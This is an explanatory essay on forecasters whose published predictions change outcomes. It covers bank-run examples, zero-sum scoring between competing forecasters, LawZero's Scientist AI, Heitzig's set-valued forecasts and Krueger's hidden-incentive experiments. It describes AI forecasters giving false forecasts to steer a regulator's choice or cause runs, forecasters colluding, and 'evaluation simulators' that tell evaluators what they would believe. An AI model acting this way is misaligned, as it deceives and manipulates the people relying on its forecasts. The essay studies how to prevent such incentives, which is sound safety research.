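Boeken and colleagues show that even the forecast for the chosen option may be false. Suppose one option succeeds with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.1, but readers choose the second only if its forecast is exactly 0.2. An honest forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster that announces 0.2 for the second option has an expected squared error of 0.10, so it scores better by giving a false forecast for the option readers choose. Readers are unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows that an ordinary scoring rule can't guarantee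 correct forecasts when designers don't know how readers will choose.

### Paying for good outcomes or subtracting the uncertainty

One remedy is to reward the forecaster according to how well things turn out for the reader. If the regulator wants to save the bank, the forecaster could receive 1 point when the bank survives. The forecaster would then have an incentive to get the regulator to choose the merger, but it could exaggerate the merger's chances without penalty. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small reward for accuracy. This reward must be smaller than the difference in value between any two options, which here is 0.5, so that a gain in accuracy never outweighs the loss from a worse choice. If the accuracy reward is 0.4 times (1 minus the squared error), the expected total score is 0.904 for honest forecasts and 0.464 for the false ones in the table.

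This rule keeps the incentive to control the outcome but directs it towards what the regulator wants. The designers must therefore be able to put a value on every outcome. Hudson adds that the rule can fail if the outcome changes the reader's preferences or ability to report them.

Boeken and colleagues also propose removing the reward for making events easier to predict. The expected squared error of a published forecast is (p − f(p))², its squared distance from the true probability, plus the uncertainty that remains even if the forecast is correct. If the newspaper scores only the squared distance, the best forecast for the gradual bank is 1/3 instead of 0. For the weak bank, forecasts of 0.3 and 0.95 score equally, so the forecaster no longer gains from a run. The regulator's forecaster can still get the loan chosen by lying about the merger, but it gains nothing by doing so.

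The newspaper can't observe the true probability f(p), so it has to estimate the squared distance from several cases. If n similar banks receive the same forecast p and a share r of them fail, an unbiased estimate is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

Suppose the newspaper forecasts 0.3 for 20 banks and 8 of them fail. The estimate is 0.01 − 0.24/19, or about −0.003. It can be negative in one sample, but its average over many samples is zero when the forecast is correct. The method needs at least two independent outcomes for each option that readers take. Bank failures may not be independent, because a run on one bank can spread to others.

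In 2011, Chen and colleagues proposed that the decision-maker choose at random, with every option having some chance of being chosen. The score for an option's forecast is divided by the option's probability of being chosen, so each forecast has the same weight on average and the forecaster can't gain by making one option more likely. But the decision-maker would sometimes have to choose a terrible option, and Hudson doubts that people could commit to this. Very small probabilities would also require a very large amount of data.

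### Making two forecasters compete

Hudson's solution is to score each forecaster relative to another. With squared error, the first forecaster receives

S₁ = (p₂ − y)² − (p₁ − y)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the chosen option and y is what happens. The second forecaster receives the same number with the opposite sign, so one's gain is always the other's loss. If the option succeeds with probability q, the first forecaster's expected score is

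(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)²

The unavoidable uncertainty, q(1 − q), cancels out. Getting the regulator to choose an option that is easier to predict helps both forecasters equally, so it doesn't improve either one's relative score. With more than two forecasters, each receives its own score minus the average of the others' scores.

The regulator also needs a rule for choosing an option when the forecasters disagree. Hudson's main theorem assumes the regulator takes the highest forecast for each option and chooses the option whose highest forecast is best. If the first forecaster puts the merger at 0.05 but the second puts it at 0.6, the regulator still chooses the merger, and the first forecaster's expected score is −0.55², or about −0.30.

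The theorem assumes that all the forecasters know the true probability for every option. Honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report. There may be other equilibria, but in all of them the regulator takes the best option and every forecaster reports that option's true probability.

In the proof, each forecaster can guarantee an expected score of at least zero by being honest about everything. The scores add up to zero, so in equilibrium each forecaster's expected score is exactly zero. If a forecaster gives any option a probability above 0.6, the merger's true probability, the regulator will choose an overrated option. Another forecaster can then be honest about that option without changing the choice, because only the highest forecast counts. This would give the honest forecaster an expected score above zero, so the original forecasts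 can't be an equilibrium.

Now suppose nobody overrates an option in this way, but somebody underrates the merger. Another forecaster can put it at 0.6, which gets the merger chosen and again earns more than zero on average. So in equilibrium everyone must put the merger at 0.6.

The graph still contains the path from each forecast through the regulator's decision and the outcome to the score, so it admits an instrumental control incentive. To test whether this model has one, we can keep both forecasters' honest reports but have the regulator choose the loan, as it would in response to a false one. Both forecasters are also right about the loan, so their expected scores stay at zero and the model doesn't have the incentive.

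Hudson also proves that any symmetric scoring rule with this guarantee for every reader's preferences must have the same zero-sum form, so designers are unlikely to get these incentives by accident. But they don't have to assign a value to each outcome, because the regulator can compare the forecasts and choose.

The options have to be specific enough, because if "merger" could mean a merger with any of five banks, a forecaster might still influence which one the regulator chooses. Hudson shows that the regulator can handle a long list of detailed options by repeatedly dividing it in half and asking for forecasts about each half, so a thousand options would need about ten comparisons.

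### Testing the competition

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user was more likely to choose actions with better predicted outcomes. To make manipulation easy to learn, training adjusted each forecast based on both its accuracy and its effect on the user's choice.

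Without zero-sum scoring, the model became very accurate about the actions the user took. Its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both accuracy across all actions and the user's results kept improving. The model competed against a copy of itself, which training treated as fixed during each update. In one version the two made identical forecasts, and in another, random changes inside the model made them disagree slightly.

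Hudson then tried to retrain a model that had already learned to manipulate the user. Competition between identical copies had almost the same effect as ignoring the forecast's influence on the user's choice, since the two methods adjust the model in nearly the same way. Competition between slightly different copies reduced manipulation faster and further than ignoring the influence did, but its advantage over competition between identical copies wasn't statistically significant.

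The simulated user had some chance of choosing any action, so the main experiments didn't directly test the theorem about someone who always chooses the action that looks best. Hudson reports no major change when the user chose only among actions that looked better than average, which is closer to that case but still random.

### Unequal knowledge and collusion

The assumption that all the forecasters know the truth is important. Suppose the true probability that the loan would save the bank is 0.4, but only the first forecaster knows this. The second thinks it is 0.1, and both know that the merger would work with probability 0.6. If both report honestly, the regulator chooses the merger and each forecaster expects a score of zero.

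The first forecaster can do better by announcing 0.61 for the loan. The regulator chooses the loan, and the first forecaster's expected score is

(0.1 − 0.4)² − (0.61 − 0.4)² ≈ 0.046

The first forecaster is wrong by 0.21, but its competitor is wrong by 0.30, so the first gains by exaggerating an option its competitor misunderstands. As a result, the bank's chance of survival falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Hudson presents the same mechanism as an advantage when everyone knows the truth, because it discourages forecasters from lying too much about options that nobody is expected to take. When the second forecaster is merely ignorant, its mistake leads to a worse outcome for the regulator.

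Unequal knowledge doesn't always cause harm. If the second forecaster underrated the merger instead, the first could earn points by giving its true probability, and the regulator would still choose the merger. In Hudson's simulation, disagreement between the copies didn't make them dishonest, but they were copies of one model and differed only slightly. Forecasters from two companies might differ much more in what they know.

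Collusion is a different problem. Suppose both forecasters announce 0.05 for the merger and 0.1 for the loan, when the true probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.1. The regulator chooses the loan and both score zero, as they would if they were honest. Either could score about 0.30 by breaking the agreement and announcing 0.6 for the merger, so the scoring rule makes collusion unstable. But neither loses points while the collusion lasts, so two systems that both wanted the bank to fail for reasons unrelated to their scores could cooperate, and two copies of one system might do so without communicating.

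Cooperation among forecasters can also help the regulator. With three or more forecasters, one honest forecaster may be unable to get the best option chosen if the regulator averages the forecasts instead of using the highest. Hudson (2024), in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, proves that the guarantee holds again, for regulators with suitably consistent preferences, if we consider only equilibria in which no group can gain by changing its reports together. Whenever a dishonest forecaster keeps the best option from being chosen, the others can correct the forecasts together, which raises their scores and lowers the dishonest forecaster's.

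The analysis above concerns forecasts that can affect a decision. In the discussion of *Safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, Hudson agrees that the method is hard to incorporate into pre-training, where a model learns from data that its predictions can't affect.

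## Can training on fixed past data remove the incentive?

A forecaster that learns only from past records can't change the events it learns from. Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, tries to preserve this property in a forecaster whose answers people will read and act on. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the incentive to make a prediction come true with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose a World Cup match and then loses it on purpose. A forecaster trained only on matches already played would gain nothing by losing the next one.

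Bengio and colleagues want to train the forecaster to match a Bayesian posterior as closely as possible. The posterior starts from a prior, which gives some probability to every causal model the forecaster can express and generally favours simple ones. Past records then raise the probability of the models that explain them well. The posterior probability of an event is the average of the probabilities that the models give it, weighted by each model's updated probability.

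Suppose there are two equally likely models of the weak bank. In the first, depositors ignore the newspaper and the bank fails with probability 0.3. In the second, they withdraw after any alarming forecast (at least 0.5), and the bank then fails with probability 0.95. If the records contain no published forecasts, the posterior probability of failure after an alarming forecast is 0.625. If the records instead contain three alarming forecasts about weak banks, each followed by a failure, that probability rises to 0.93, because three failures in a row have probability 0.86 in the second model but only 0.03 in the first. The forecaster has learned from these records that its readers react to forecasts, even though it was never rewarded for causing a reaction.

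The training data also separate facts from claims. If a bank's chairman says that the bank is sound, the dataset records that he said so, and the forecaster has to estimate whether the bank is sound. LawZero is concerned that a system trained to imitate what people write may also imitate their goals. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the data into this form has to achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for doing it.

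### A loss that the forecasts can't reach

We can draw this as a causal influence diagram in which the decision node M is the forecaster that training selects, instead of a single forecast. Training uses a fixed dataset D to reduce a loss L, which gives the arrows D→M, D→L and M→L. Once the newspaper starts publishing, a path M→F→A→Y also runs from the forecaster through its forecasts and the depositors to the banks. No arrow leads from F, A or Y to L, because D was complete before anyone read a forecast. The graphical test therefore rules out an instrumental control incentive on all three.

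This result holds only if the designers choose the forecaster solely by its loss on the past data. Suppose they have two versions that fit the past equally well, but one announces 0.3 for weak banks and the other 0.95. They try each version in a different town for a month and keep the one with the lower squared error. The expected squared errors are 0.21 and 0.0475, so they will probably keep the version that causes runs.

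Bengio and colleagues require that the training objective, the updates and the choice between saved versions not depend on what the deployed answers cause, or on what anyone predicts they would cause. They call this property "consequence invariance". The rule is hard to follow because people usually decide which forecaster to trust by looking at its live record. A company that kept funding whichever design had the best public record would gradually break the rule, even if each training run complied with it.

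### When later runs learn from affected data

The outcomes of published forecasts may enter the dataset for a later training run. This adds a path F→A→Y→D₂→L₂, where D₂ is the new dataset and L₂ is the next run's loss. But the designers use L₂ to select the next forecaster, so the present one has no incentive to reduce it. It would have that incentive if the designers trained it on the total of both losses, as in the weekly newspaper example.

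Data affected by earlier forecasts can still change later ones, even when no forecaster has an incentive to cause that change. The gradual bank, for example, becomes more likely to fail as the published forecast rises. If each run is trained on how often such banks failed but not on what the newspaper had announced, the first run produces a forecast of 0.2, the second 0.28 and the third 0.312, and later runs approach 1/3, as readers' corrections did. The forecast for the failing bank would jump from 0.6 to 0.95 in the second run and stay there.

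To prevent this drift, the records have to include the published forecasts, and the forecaster has to treat them as causes. This is why Bengio and colleagues' forecaster treats publication as an intervention. If the editor asks what would happen after announcing 0.95 for a strong bank, the answer should account for a possible run without assuming that the bank was weak.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe accurately predicting the effects of answers the system may never give as an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. This should teach the forecaster that publishing a forecast can have effects, but it may teach it little about how depositors behave in a panic.

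### Treating equally likely futures alike

A ban on rewarding consequences governs how people write the training code. Bengio and colleagues also want a mathematical property that a forecaster or a training process either has or lacks. The idea behind it, as Fornasiere and colleagues explain, is that a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another when everything else is equal, as a chess engine prefers winning to losing.

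Let σ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and doesn't alter the prior probability of any event. For example, σ might swap heads and tails for every fair coin that people will toss tomorrow. A forecaster Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

where Q(y | x) is its probability for y given x, and σy is the event y after relabelling.

The posterior has this property. Its answer to the relabelled question is

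P₀(σy and σx and D) / P₀(σx and D)

where P₀ is the prior. The dataset D belongs to the past, so relabelling leaves it unchanged. The top line is therefore the prior probability of the relabelled version of "y and x and D". Since relabelling doesn't alter prior probabilities, this equals P₀(y and x and D). The same argument turns the bottom line into P₀(x and D), and the ratio is the posterior's answer to the original question.

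A forecaster that answers 0.5 to everything is also consequence-invariant, so the property doesn't guarantee accuracy. A partly trained forecaster will almost certainly lack the property, because its errors won't be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the training process to be symmetrical instead. The loss must be the same for a forecaster and its relabelled version, and training must be as likely to make a given change to one as the corresponding change to the other. A loss that rewarded bringing about one of two equally likely futures would fail this test, because swapping the futures would reverse which one was rewarded. Bengio and colleagues leave to future work the question of exactly how this symmetry relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

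### What the symmetry rules out

The main example is a random walk. A counter starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. The forecaster announces the probability of a step to the right, and any probability it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. The forecaster could therefore steer the counter to 10 while making only correct forecasts, by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

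Swapping left and right throughout the future does not change this world if the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely. A consequence-invariant forecaster must then announce probabilities that add up to 1 at any two mirror-image positions, such as −5 and 5.

| What the forecaster does | Probability of a right step at −5 | Probability of a right step at 5 | Does the symmetry allow it? |
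|---|---|---|---|
| Steers to 10 | 3/4 | 3/4 | No |
| Steers to 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | Yes |
| Steers to 10 or −10, whichever is nearer | 1/4 | 3/4 | Yes |
| Doesn't steer | 1/2 | 1/2 | Yes |

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that steering to 0 is allowed, because 0 is its own mirror image. The third row follows from the same condition. The forecaster can't choose between 10 and −10, but it can make sure the counter ends up near one of them. If both extremes were harmful, the symmetry would give no protection.

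More symmetries give more protection. In a second example, the counter moves around a circle, and its starting point is chosen at random after deployment. All positions are then equivalent, so a consequence-invariant forecaster can't steer towards any particular one.

The weak bank has no obvious symmetry of this kind. Failure and survival have different probabilities, so no permitted relabelling swaps them. The proposal's safety for the bank depends much more on the absence of any reward for causing a run than on symmetry.

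### How likely is training to produce a dangerous forecaster?

Even without such a reward, training might produce a dangerous forecaster by accident. Bengio and colleagues try to bound the probability of this.

They first add a guardrail, which uses the forecaster to estimate how much publishing an answer would raise the probability of some harm that the designers have named. It measures the rise in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), and withholds the answer if the rise reaches a threshold. If the harm is the bank's failure and the threshold is 1, a guardrail with accurate estimates would make these decisions:

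| Forecast | Probability of failure if withheld | Probability of failure if published | Rise in log-odds | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual bank, 1/3 | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.69 | Publish |
| Weak bank, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | Publish |
| Weak bank, 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 3.79 | Withhold |
| Failing bank, 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.95 | 2.54 | Withhold |

Withholding an answer can itself affect the outcome, although the method assumes it is the cautious choice. For example, if a newspaper rates every bank in town except one, the omission may start a run on that bank.

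A forecaster counts as dangerous if deploying it behind its own guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen limit over the whole deployment. Bengio and colleagues group forecasters into bands with similar training losses. Let R be the largest share of dangerous forecasters in any band before training, when the forecasters are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band. Then at every step of training,

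probability of a dangerous forecaster ≤ C × R

Within each band, the share of dangerous forecasters is at most C × R, so the average over all the bands is also at most C × R.

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But if C were a billion, the bound would be 1, which holds for any probability. The theorem requires only that C be finite, so the case for safety depends on separate arguments that both R and C are small.

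For R, the argument is that serious harm needs many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the forecaster acting as a guardrail for a mental health chatbot, where harming 100 users would require it to misjudge 100 conversation turns with each user. If each error had a 1 per cent probability and the errors were independent, the chance of making all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Independence would be a poor assumption for a neural network, because a single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause thousands of errors in the same direction.

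The argument concerns harms that require either many errors or very large ones, so it applies less well to a run on one bank, which a single bad forecast may be enough to cause.

For C, the argument is that training doesn't reward forecasters for being dangerous, so it could favour dangerous ones only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something it does reward. This seems plausible, but nobody has measured it. Bengio and colleagues say that neither R nor C can be calculated directly in practice. Testers could show that R is too large by finding many dangerous forecasters with similar losses, but failing to find any wouldn't show that R is small.

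The paper also gives a simpler argument for readers who doubt the bound. With enough training, the forecaster approaches the posterior, so it is safe if the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The posterior's safety there is a further assumption, because many forecasts that each pass the guardrail could still add up to a large risk.

Both arguments use the posterior's estimate of harm to measure danger. If the dataset contains no sign that forecasts can cause runs, that estimate may be low even for a forecaster that causes them. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the data would reveal the relevant hazards. They also leave out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, and cases where several such forecasters interact, like the two newspapers whose forecasts kept a run going.

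### Who chooses between self-consistent forecasts?

Even when the effect of each announcement is known, the outer code, which Bengio and colleagues call the Scaffold, still has to choose which one to print. For the weak bank, it has to choose between 0.3 and 0.95 by criteria that people can audit.

Some permitted criteria don't determine which forecast to choose. The outer code could pick the forecast that agrees most closely with its own effects, but 0.3 and 0.95 both agree perfectly. It could instead pick the forecast with the lower predicted probability of harm, which is 0.3. The outer code would then be choosing a forecast for its consequences, which training must not do, but people can read this rule and object to it. They also have to decide what counts as harm, and for many questions, such as who will win an election, they won't agree on which outcome is harmful.

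Fornasiere and colleagues mention a neutral rule, which is to pick the prediction that commits least about the future. Heitzig develops a similar but more precise rule, in which the system reports a set of probabilities.

### A set that stays correct however readers narrow it

In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and investors will also see the answer. Publishing a forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would make that forecast correct. The system would still have to choose between conflicting answers if it were allowed to report any set that contains the probability resulting from the set's publication. The set containing only 0.1 meets this condition, and so does the set containing only 0.9. The whole range from 0 to 1 also meets it, but gives the founder no information.

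Heitzig therefore asks for more. Let f(C) be the probability of the event if the system reports the set C. Readers might take only part of the report seriously, so the set must satisfy

C = {f(C′) : C′ is any part of C}

This means that C contains exactly the probabilities that result when readers act on one of the parts. The parts include the empty set, which stands for getting no answer, so C always contains the probability that would apply if the system said nothing.

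Several sets may satisfy the equation, but one is always contained in all the others, and the system reports this smallest set. It exists by the Knaster–Tarski theorem, because enlarging a set can only add to the reactions that its parts produce. We can often find it by starting with the probability when nobody gets an answer, adding the reactions to every part of the set so far, and repeating until nothing new appears. Sometimes the process never ends, and the set must also include the limits that its members approach.

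For the weak bank, the process starts with 0.3, and announcing 0.3 leaves the probability unchanged, so the report contains only 0.3. For the failing bank, the process starts with 0.6. Announcing 0.6 causes a run, so the process adds the number 0.95 to the report. If depositors also run when they see both numbers, the process adds nothing further.

The answer is simpler if the system may report only intervals. Heitzig proves a result for cases where the reaction to a single forecast changes continuously and never falls as the forecast rises, and the reaction to a range stays within the reactions to the individual numbers in it. In these cases, the smallest interval runs from the probability when nobody gets an answer to the self-consistent forecast reached by repeatedly announcing the latest result. For the gradual bank, this is the same sequence that repeated retraining produced, so the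 report is "between 0.2 and 1/3".

### What a set-valued answer costs

The reported set can be much vaguer than it needs to be. Once depositors have read a report of 0.6 and 0.95 for the failing bank, the true probability is 0.95. The report includes 0.6 only because that would have been the correct probability if nobody had read a report. A single forecast of 0.95 would be more informative and would still be correct after depositors read it, but Heitzig's equation excludes it.

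The starting point can also determine which self-consistent forecasts the set leaves out. In Heitzig's version of the startup example, the chance of success without an answer is 0.4. The smallest set covers roughly 0.10 to 0.26, with a few isolated points up to 0.40, and contains neither 0.8 nor 0.9. The isolated points appear because uncertainty unsettles this founder, which violates the second condition of the interval result. A founder would probably find such an answer hard to use.

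Heitzig offers a more even-handed variant, the smallest set that both satisfies the equation and contains every self-consistent single forecast. For the startup, this is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. For the weak bank, it would include both 0.3 and 0.95, and depositors who act on the worst number would withdraw their money, causing a run. The smallest set without the added requirement wouldn't cause that run. Both variants are fixed rules that leave the system no discretion, but whoever chooses between them may be deciding whether the bank survives.

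A neutral rule can also do more harm than one that favours some outcomes over others. Suppose rumours have left a bank with a 0.6 probability of failure if the newspaper prints nothing. A forecast below 0.5 would calm depositors and reduce this to 0.2, while any higher forecast would cause a run and raise it to 0.95. Heitzig's smallest set contains 0.6 and 0.95, and publishing it would start the run. With an outer rule that favoured the less harmful self-consistent forecast, the newspaper would print 0.2, which would be correct and might save the bank.

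Heitzig suggests training the network only to give an ordinary probability for each hypothetical report, then using a separate search to find the set. The network can be trained with a normal proper scoring rule, as long as training never adjusts it according to which set the search finds. But the result can be observed only for the report that the newspaper publishes, and Heitzig leaves open how to learn the reactions to the others.

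### Objections to Scientist AI

A sufficiently capable forecaster might develop goals of its own even if training never rewards them. Bengio and colleagues reply that to act on such goals, it would have to depart from the posterior in a coordinated way. The loss penalises such departures, and they expect them to be rare. They acknowledge that the network may encode beliefs that never appear in its stated reasoning. Their reply therefore depends on the arguments that R and C are small.

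*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a post about an earlier version of the proposal, objects that honest answers can be dangerous too. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might describe a plan that includes building an AI agent to do it. The guardrail could withhold such an answer if it recognised the danger, but consequence invariance wouldn't help, because the harm would come from people following accurate advice. LawZero describes a similar limit of disinterest, which is that the forecaster can predict whether an action would break a moral principle but doesn't care about the principle.

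The same post argues that a system can't learn what causes what without acting, since many causal models fit the same correlations. A commenter replied that background assumptions help, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. The author answered that a system relying on these assumptions would only be indexing what people already know. That answer seems too pessimistic, because past records include the results of other people's experiments. The post's argument is stronger for predicting how readers will react to a new kind of forecast, since nobody may have run that experiment.

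Another worry, a practical one, is that the system will arrive too late. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Bengio said that LawZero could reuse most existing training techniques and data, and that the forecaster could soon serve as a guardrail for other companies' AI agents. But LawZero had raised only about $35 million, and a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Bengio answered that the stakes justify trying several approaches even if none is certain to work.

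He also described a next step, turning the forecaster into an agent by asking it which action would probably achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. Such an agent would choose actions for their consequences, and the forecaster's safety bound doesn't cover it.

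## Do trained forecasters behave as the diagram predicts?

A causal influence diagram shows the incentives of an optimal policy, and training may not produce one. Everitt and colleagues state the assumption of optimality in their catalogue of safety frameworks, where the diagrams describe a system that "knows" its situation, either because its designers built it for that situation or because earlier training prepared it. A system that is frozen after training no longer receives a score, but Everitt and colleagues argue that it still acts as if it were maximising the score it had in training, so the diagram can still predict its behaviour.

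The diagram's prediction can be wrong in either direction. A forecaster may never learn to use an influence that would improve its score. Another may be trained only on events it couldn't affect, then start steering events once people read its forecasts.

### Refitting the forecast or maximising the score

Suppose a newspaper publishes the same forecast for many banks, each with the reaction function f(p) = 0.2 + 0.4p. It then refits by publishing the share of banks that failed as its next forecast. A second newspaper tries slightly higher and lower forecasts and moves towards whichever has the lower squared error. Both newspapers have the same readers, scoring rule and diagram.

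The first newspaper treats the outcomes as fixed when it adjusts its forecast, so the slope it follows is 2(p − f(p)). The second measures the error after readers have reacted, so its slope includes the forecast's effect on the banks. For these banks, that slope is 0.4p. If both newspapers start at 0.2 and move against their slopes by half the slope's size, their forecasts are:

| Round | Outcomes treated as fixed | Effect on outcomes included |
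|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.312 | 0.128 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.102 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0 |

Only the second newspaper behaves as the diagram's optimal forecaster would, because it ends with the false forecast that scores best. The first ends with a correct forecast.

Repeated refitting doesn't always settle on one forecast. In the Covid-19 example, a forecast of 0 leads to many infections, so the next forecast is 1. That forecast prevents the infections, so the next one is 0 again. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that refitting reliably settles if the loss function is well behaved and the world responds smoothly enough to the predictions. Finding the best-scoring prediction is usually much harder, because the learner has to explore how the world would respond to every other prediction.

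A learner can therefore follow the right slope and still miss the optimal policy. For the weak bank, a learner that starts at 0.3 and takes small steps will stay there, because its expected error rises from 0.21 to 0.25 as the forecast approaches 0.5. It would have to jump past 0.5 to reach the lower error that comes from causing a run.

Refitting can also preserve a harmful forecast. If the newspaper starts by announcing 0.95 for weak banks, 95 per cent of them fail and refitting keeps the forecast at 0.95. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, but also shows that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. His result measures accuracy statistically across many cases, so it doesn't conflict with the Covid-19 example, where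 no single forecast is correct. In that example, a forecaster that alternated between 0.49 and 0.51 would be right on average, since infections would spread half the time.

### Which training signals include the forecast's influence?

Most supervised learning works like refitting, because the training program treats the recorded outcome as a constant when it calculates how to adjust the forecaster. Hudson lists four ways that a forecaster could still come to exploit its influence on the outcome. It could search for the forecast with the best expected score. Its designers, or competition between companies, could select among several forecasters. A forecaster trained on historical data could generalise badly when it knows that its forecasts affect events. Finally, designers could develop it by a method other than gradient descent.

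What matters in each case is whether the signal that changes the forecaster depends on how readers reacted.

| How the forecaster learns | Does the signal include its influence? | Forecast for the gradual bank |
|---|---|---|
| Moves towards recorded outcomes | No | 1/3 |
| Tries forecasts and repeats those that scored well | Yes | 0 |
| Searches using a model of how readers react | Yes, as far as the model is right | 0 |
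| Refits, but designers keep the versions with the best live records | Yes, through the designers' choice | Between 0 and 1/3, depending on how strong the selection is |

Selection can be weak when two versions have similar expected errors. Suppose one version announces 0.3 for gradual banks and another announces 0.36. Their expected errors are 0.218 and 0.226, a difference that random variation would easily hide. Each version would need to make about 840 forecasts before the difference was even as large as its standard error. The earlier trial of two weak-bank forecasters in different towns would need far fewer forecasts, because their expected errors are much further apart.

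### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested this distinction in 2020 with small, simple learners. They call an incentive for a behaviour "present" if the behaviour would improve the learner's performance. The incentive is "revealed" if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would acquire the behaviour more often than by chance, and "pursued" if the learner actually behaves that way. An incentive that is present but not revealed is "hidden". The graphical test shows only whether an incentive can be present.

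Their first test used the problem described earlier, in which a false prediction for one random number makes the other easier to predict at the next step. With ordinary training, the learners almost always settled on the honest prediction of zero. The experimenters then kept the same scoring rule but added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often made the false prediction.

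The second test was a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its past self. Cooperating loses the learner half a point in the current round and gains it a full point in the next. The experimenters trained the learner to maximize only its score in the current round, so it should always have defected. It almost always learned to defect under ordinary training, but often learned to cooperate under population-based training.

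A longer time horizon only partly explains the cooperation, because cooperation appeared even when the experimenters replaced learners after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favored cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, and so tends to have a higher reward.

The same effect appeared without a population in Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action. Because the learner usually repeats its last action, it mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which loses half a point. Cooperation therefore averages about as well as defection, although defecting is always better in the current round. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time, and in longer runs this behaviour persisted for 50,000 steps. Without a particular starting point, however,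 the learner always ended up defecting.

This result matters for the proposal to train each forecast only on its own error. Suppose a newspaper's alarming forecasts make banks easier to predict the next day, and it tends to publish them for weeks at a time. A method that averages the errors of alarming and calm forecasts may credit today's alarming forecast for predictability that yesterday's alarming forecast caused. The forecaster could then learn to reduce later errors even though the designers had removed them from the objective.

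Krueger and colleagues tried to prevent this by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefited from its influence. In the newspaper example, each forecaster would work in a different town every day. This "context swapping" removed most of the unwanted behaviour in both tests, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. With only ten learners and replacement after every round, learners still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

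It didn't work in their simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60 per cent accurate. Less accurate ones caused less change with population-based training than without it. A safety test on an early, weak version of a forecaster could therefore miss the problem.

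Later experiments with other small systems fit this account. The recommender learned to polarise its users, and Hudson's simulated forecaster learned to manipulate a decision. Both were trained on signals that included the effects of their own influence. The experiments show that systems can learn to steer outcomes from such signals, but not how often this would happen in practice, because their environments made steering easy to learn.

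### Two forecasters that fit the past equally well

If a forecaster is trained only on events that its forecasts could not affect, its training signal cannot reflect its influence on outcomes. Everitt and colleagues expect an ordinary supervised learner to keep acting as if its answers had no effect once people start using it. A theorem about dishonest systems gives a reason to doubt that this is guaranteed.

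*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study systems that answer questions about facts their developers can't observe. The developers choose the training situations, the scoring and the learning algorithm, but the score can depend only on what they observe. They want the system to be honest, meaning that it gives the answer it believes is most probable.

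The alternative is an "evaluation simulator", which gives the answer the evaluator would believe. Suppose a human engineer labels code as correct or faulty, and every label in the training data is right. An honest system and an evaluation simulator will both give the right labels in training. They will disagree later about code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and that the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce the evaluation simulator. Perfect feedback doesn't prevent this, because both systems receive the same feedback.

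The proof relies on a more general lemma about any two objectives that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but very different ones elsewhere:

1. Take a system that is optimal for the wrong objective in all situations.
2. In training, its policies are also optimal for the right objective, because the two objectives agree there.
3. The training method may output any system that is optimal in training, so it may output this one.
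4. In a new situation where the objectives disagree, the system does very badly by the right objective.

The lemma applies directly to forecasts, although it isn't about them. Suppose one objective scores a forecast against what would have happened if nobody had read it, and another scores it against what actually happens. On past events that no forecast affected, the two scores are identical, and 0.3 is the best forecast for the weak bank under both. Once the newspaper publishes its forecasts to trusting depositors, 0.3 is still best under the first objective, but 0.95 is best under the second. Under the first objective, announcing 0.95 has an expected error of 0.6325, compared with 0.21 for announcing 0.3. No amount of fixed historical data can therefore rule out a forecaster that causes runs.

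The lemma shows that training may produce a bad system, but doesn't give the probability. Real training methods tend to favour some of the systems that fit the data over others. Bengio and colleagues try to supply the missing probability with their bound for Scientist AI. The theorem covers only training that depends solely on the system's behaviour, so it leaves open whether developers could do better by examining the system's internal workings.

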